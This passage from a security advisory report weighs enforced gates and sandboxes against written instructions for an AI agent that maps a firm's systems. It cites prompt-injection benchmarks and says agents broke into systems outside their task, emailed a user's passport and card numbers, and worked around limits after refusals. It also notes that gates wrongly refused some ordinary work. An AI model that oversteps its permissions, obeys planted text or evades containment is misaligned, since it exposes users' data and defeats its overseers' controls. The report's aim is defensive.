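The firm should remove passwords and keys from the exported files before the agent reads them, then check the finished inventory for any that remain. Programs that search for secrets look for typical patterns, so they miss a password that resembles an ordinary word. If the files contain 50 secrets and the program catches 95% of them, two or three will remain. Running a similar program on the inventory may not help much, because it will tend to miss the same ones. If the firm discovers that the agent has read a password, it should replace that password.

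Scarfone and colleagues recommend encrypting sensitive results, storing them apart from everyday network systems and limiting access to people who need them for their work. They also recommend planning how to erase working copies, and note that files deleted in the ordinary way may be recoverable. An agent leaves more copies than a human tester does, in its memory, its logs and possibly the model provider's records. The security team needs some of those logs to investigate problems, so it should protect them as carefully as the inventory.

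Restricting readers makes an inventory less convenient, but the patching inventory avoids most of this trouble because it leaves the connections out.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

The firm could put most of these limits in the agent's instructions, which is quick and free, but it is less certain that the agent would follow them. Jing instructed three models from different companies to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked them to judge 150 cases five times each. They allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated "please execute this" as approval and allowed all of them. The other two were so cautious that they questioned legitimate deletions. A model often gave a different answer when it judged the same case again.

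OpenAI found that its production set-up could cut break-ins to under 1% of the earlier rate, which seems to contradict this. But that set-up includes a harness as well as instructions, so the wording may not account for the whole reduction. The tests also measured different things, since Jing asked models to judge single actions, while OpenAI counted how often working agents broke into systems outside their task.

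An enforced limit sits outside the model. It is usually a gate, a program that checks each action the model requests before the harness carries it out. Several research groups have measured such tools, often with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday tasks such as banking and travel booking while exposed to planted text meant to divert it. *NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written policies into rules for a gate. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) works out from the user's request which tools the task should need, then checks the agent's actions against that plan. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) limits the files, web addresses and functions that a cloud agent can use, and tests this with mock tools. Jing combined a gate with a sandbox.

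| Tool | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Jing's gate and sandbox | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| *NOMOS*, banking and messaging tasks | 44% to 71% | None carried out |
| *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* | 45.7% | About 93% fewer |
| *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, attempts to gain privileges | 99.5% | None |

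The percentages come from different attacks, so we can't use them to rank the tools. They suggest that a gate stops most of the attacks its designers anticipated. Jing's results also show that a second barrier is useful, since 30.8% of attacks succeeded before the sandbox was added.

The attacks that still succeeded often used something the rules allowed. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, one agent behind the *NOMOS* gate emailed a user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, which the written policy didn't forbid. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a completely compromised model in 609 test cases, and 18 attacks got past its limits, four of them because the policy lacked a rule about a combination of actions. The example firm's gate would have the same weakness, because it has to let the agent write to the inventory file and so can't easily stop it from writing a password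 there.

Gates also block legitimate work. Jing's system wrongly refused 11.1% of ordinary tasks, and at least 15% of ordinary tasks in the intent-graph study needed a tool that the plan had left out. Wrong refusals are a risk with a mapping agent because similar obstacles have led agents to look for ways around their limits. The refusal should tell the agent what to do next, such as recording the gap. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, feedback from the policy helped a model under attack return to its proper task.

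Better models might make gates less necessary. In a small trial, the intent-graph study found that a newer agent without any defence followed the planted instructions in none of 20 runs, though that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. However, *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (March 2026) found that carefully written attacks got four models to misuse their privileges in 79% to 91% of cases, depending on how the agent was set up. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they followed complex instructions better. The studies used different models and attacks, so newer models may well be safer against ordinary planted text but still vulnerable to attacks designed for them. Resistance to planted text also doesn't help with agents that overstep on their own initiative, as OpenAI's did.

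Enforced limits can also become less effective as agents improve. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, says that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle" because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. This applies most to agents with a strong reason to escape. An inventory agent that may answer "no access" has less reason to escape, and an agent with no live connection has fewer places to look for a weakness.

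The example firm should enforce the most important limits and use written instructions for situations it can't foresee. It should also test the limits before relying on them. Jing found four faults in the system by running attacks against it and none by reviewing its design. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its defences regularly. The firm could run a simple test in an afternoon by using the agent's identity to try to open a forbidden file, contact an outside website and change a permission.

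### When to use ordinary inventory software

The firm may not need an agent for the patching inventory. Conventional software can collect names, versions and network addresses, and it repeats the same steps each time. It is the better choice when the task only requires looking up facts, when the firm needs the results every week, or when the systems are fragile. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives to agents, including dropping tasks that have little value.

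An agent is more useful where the records are messy. If the software can't identify the owners of 30 of the 200 systems, the firm could give the agent the tags, change logs and code comments for those 30, with secrets removed, and ask it to name each system's likely owner and cite the evidence. An engineer could check the answers in a morning. The agent would never connect to a live system, and its notes would cover 15% of the systems.

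Ordinary scanning software also carries risk. Scarfone and colleagues note that some scanners log in to every machine with administrator credentials, and an intruder who took over such a scanner would gain a great deal of access. But a scanner that can't read a database reports an error and goes on to the next one without looking for another password.
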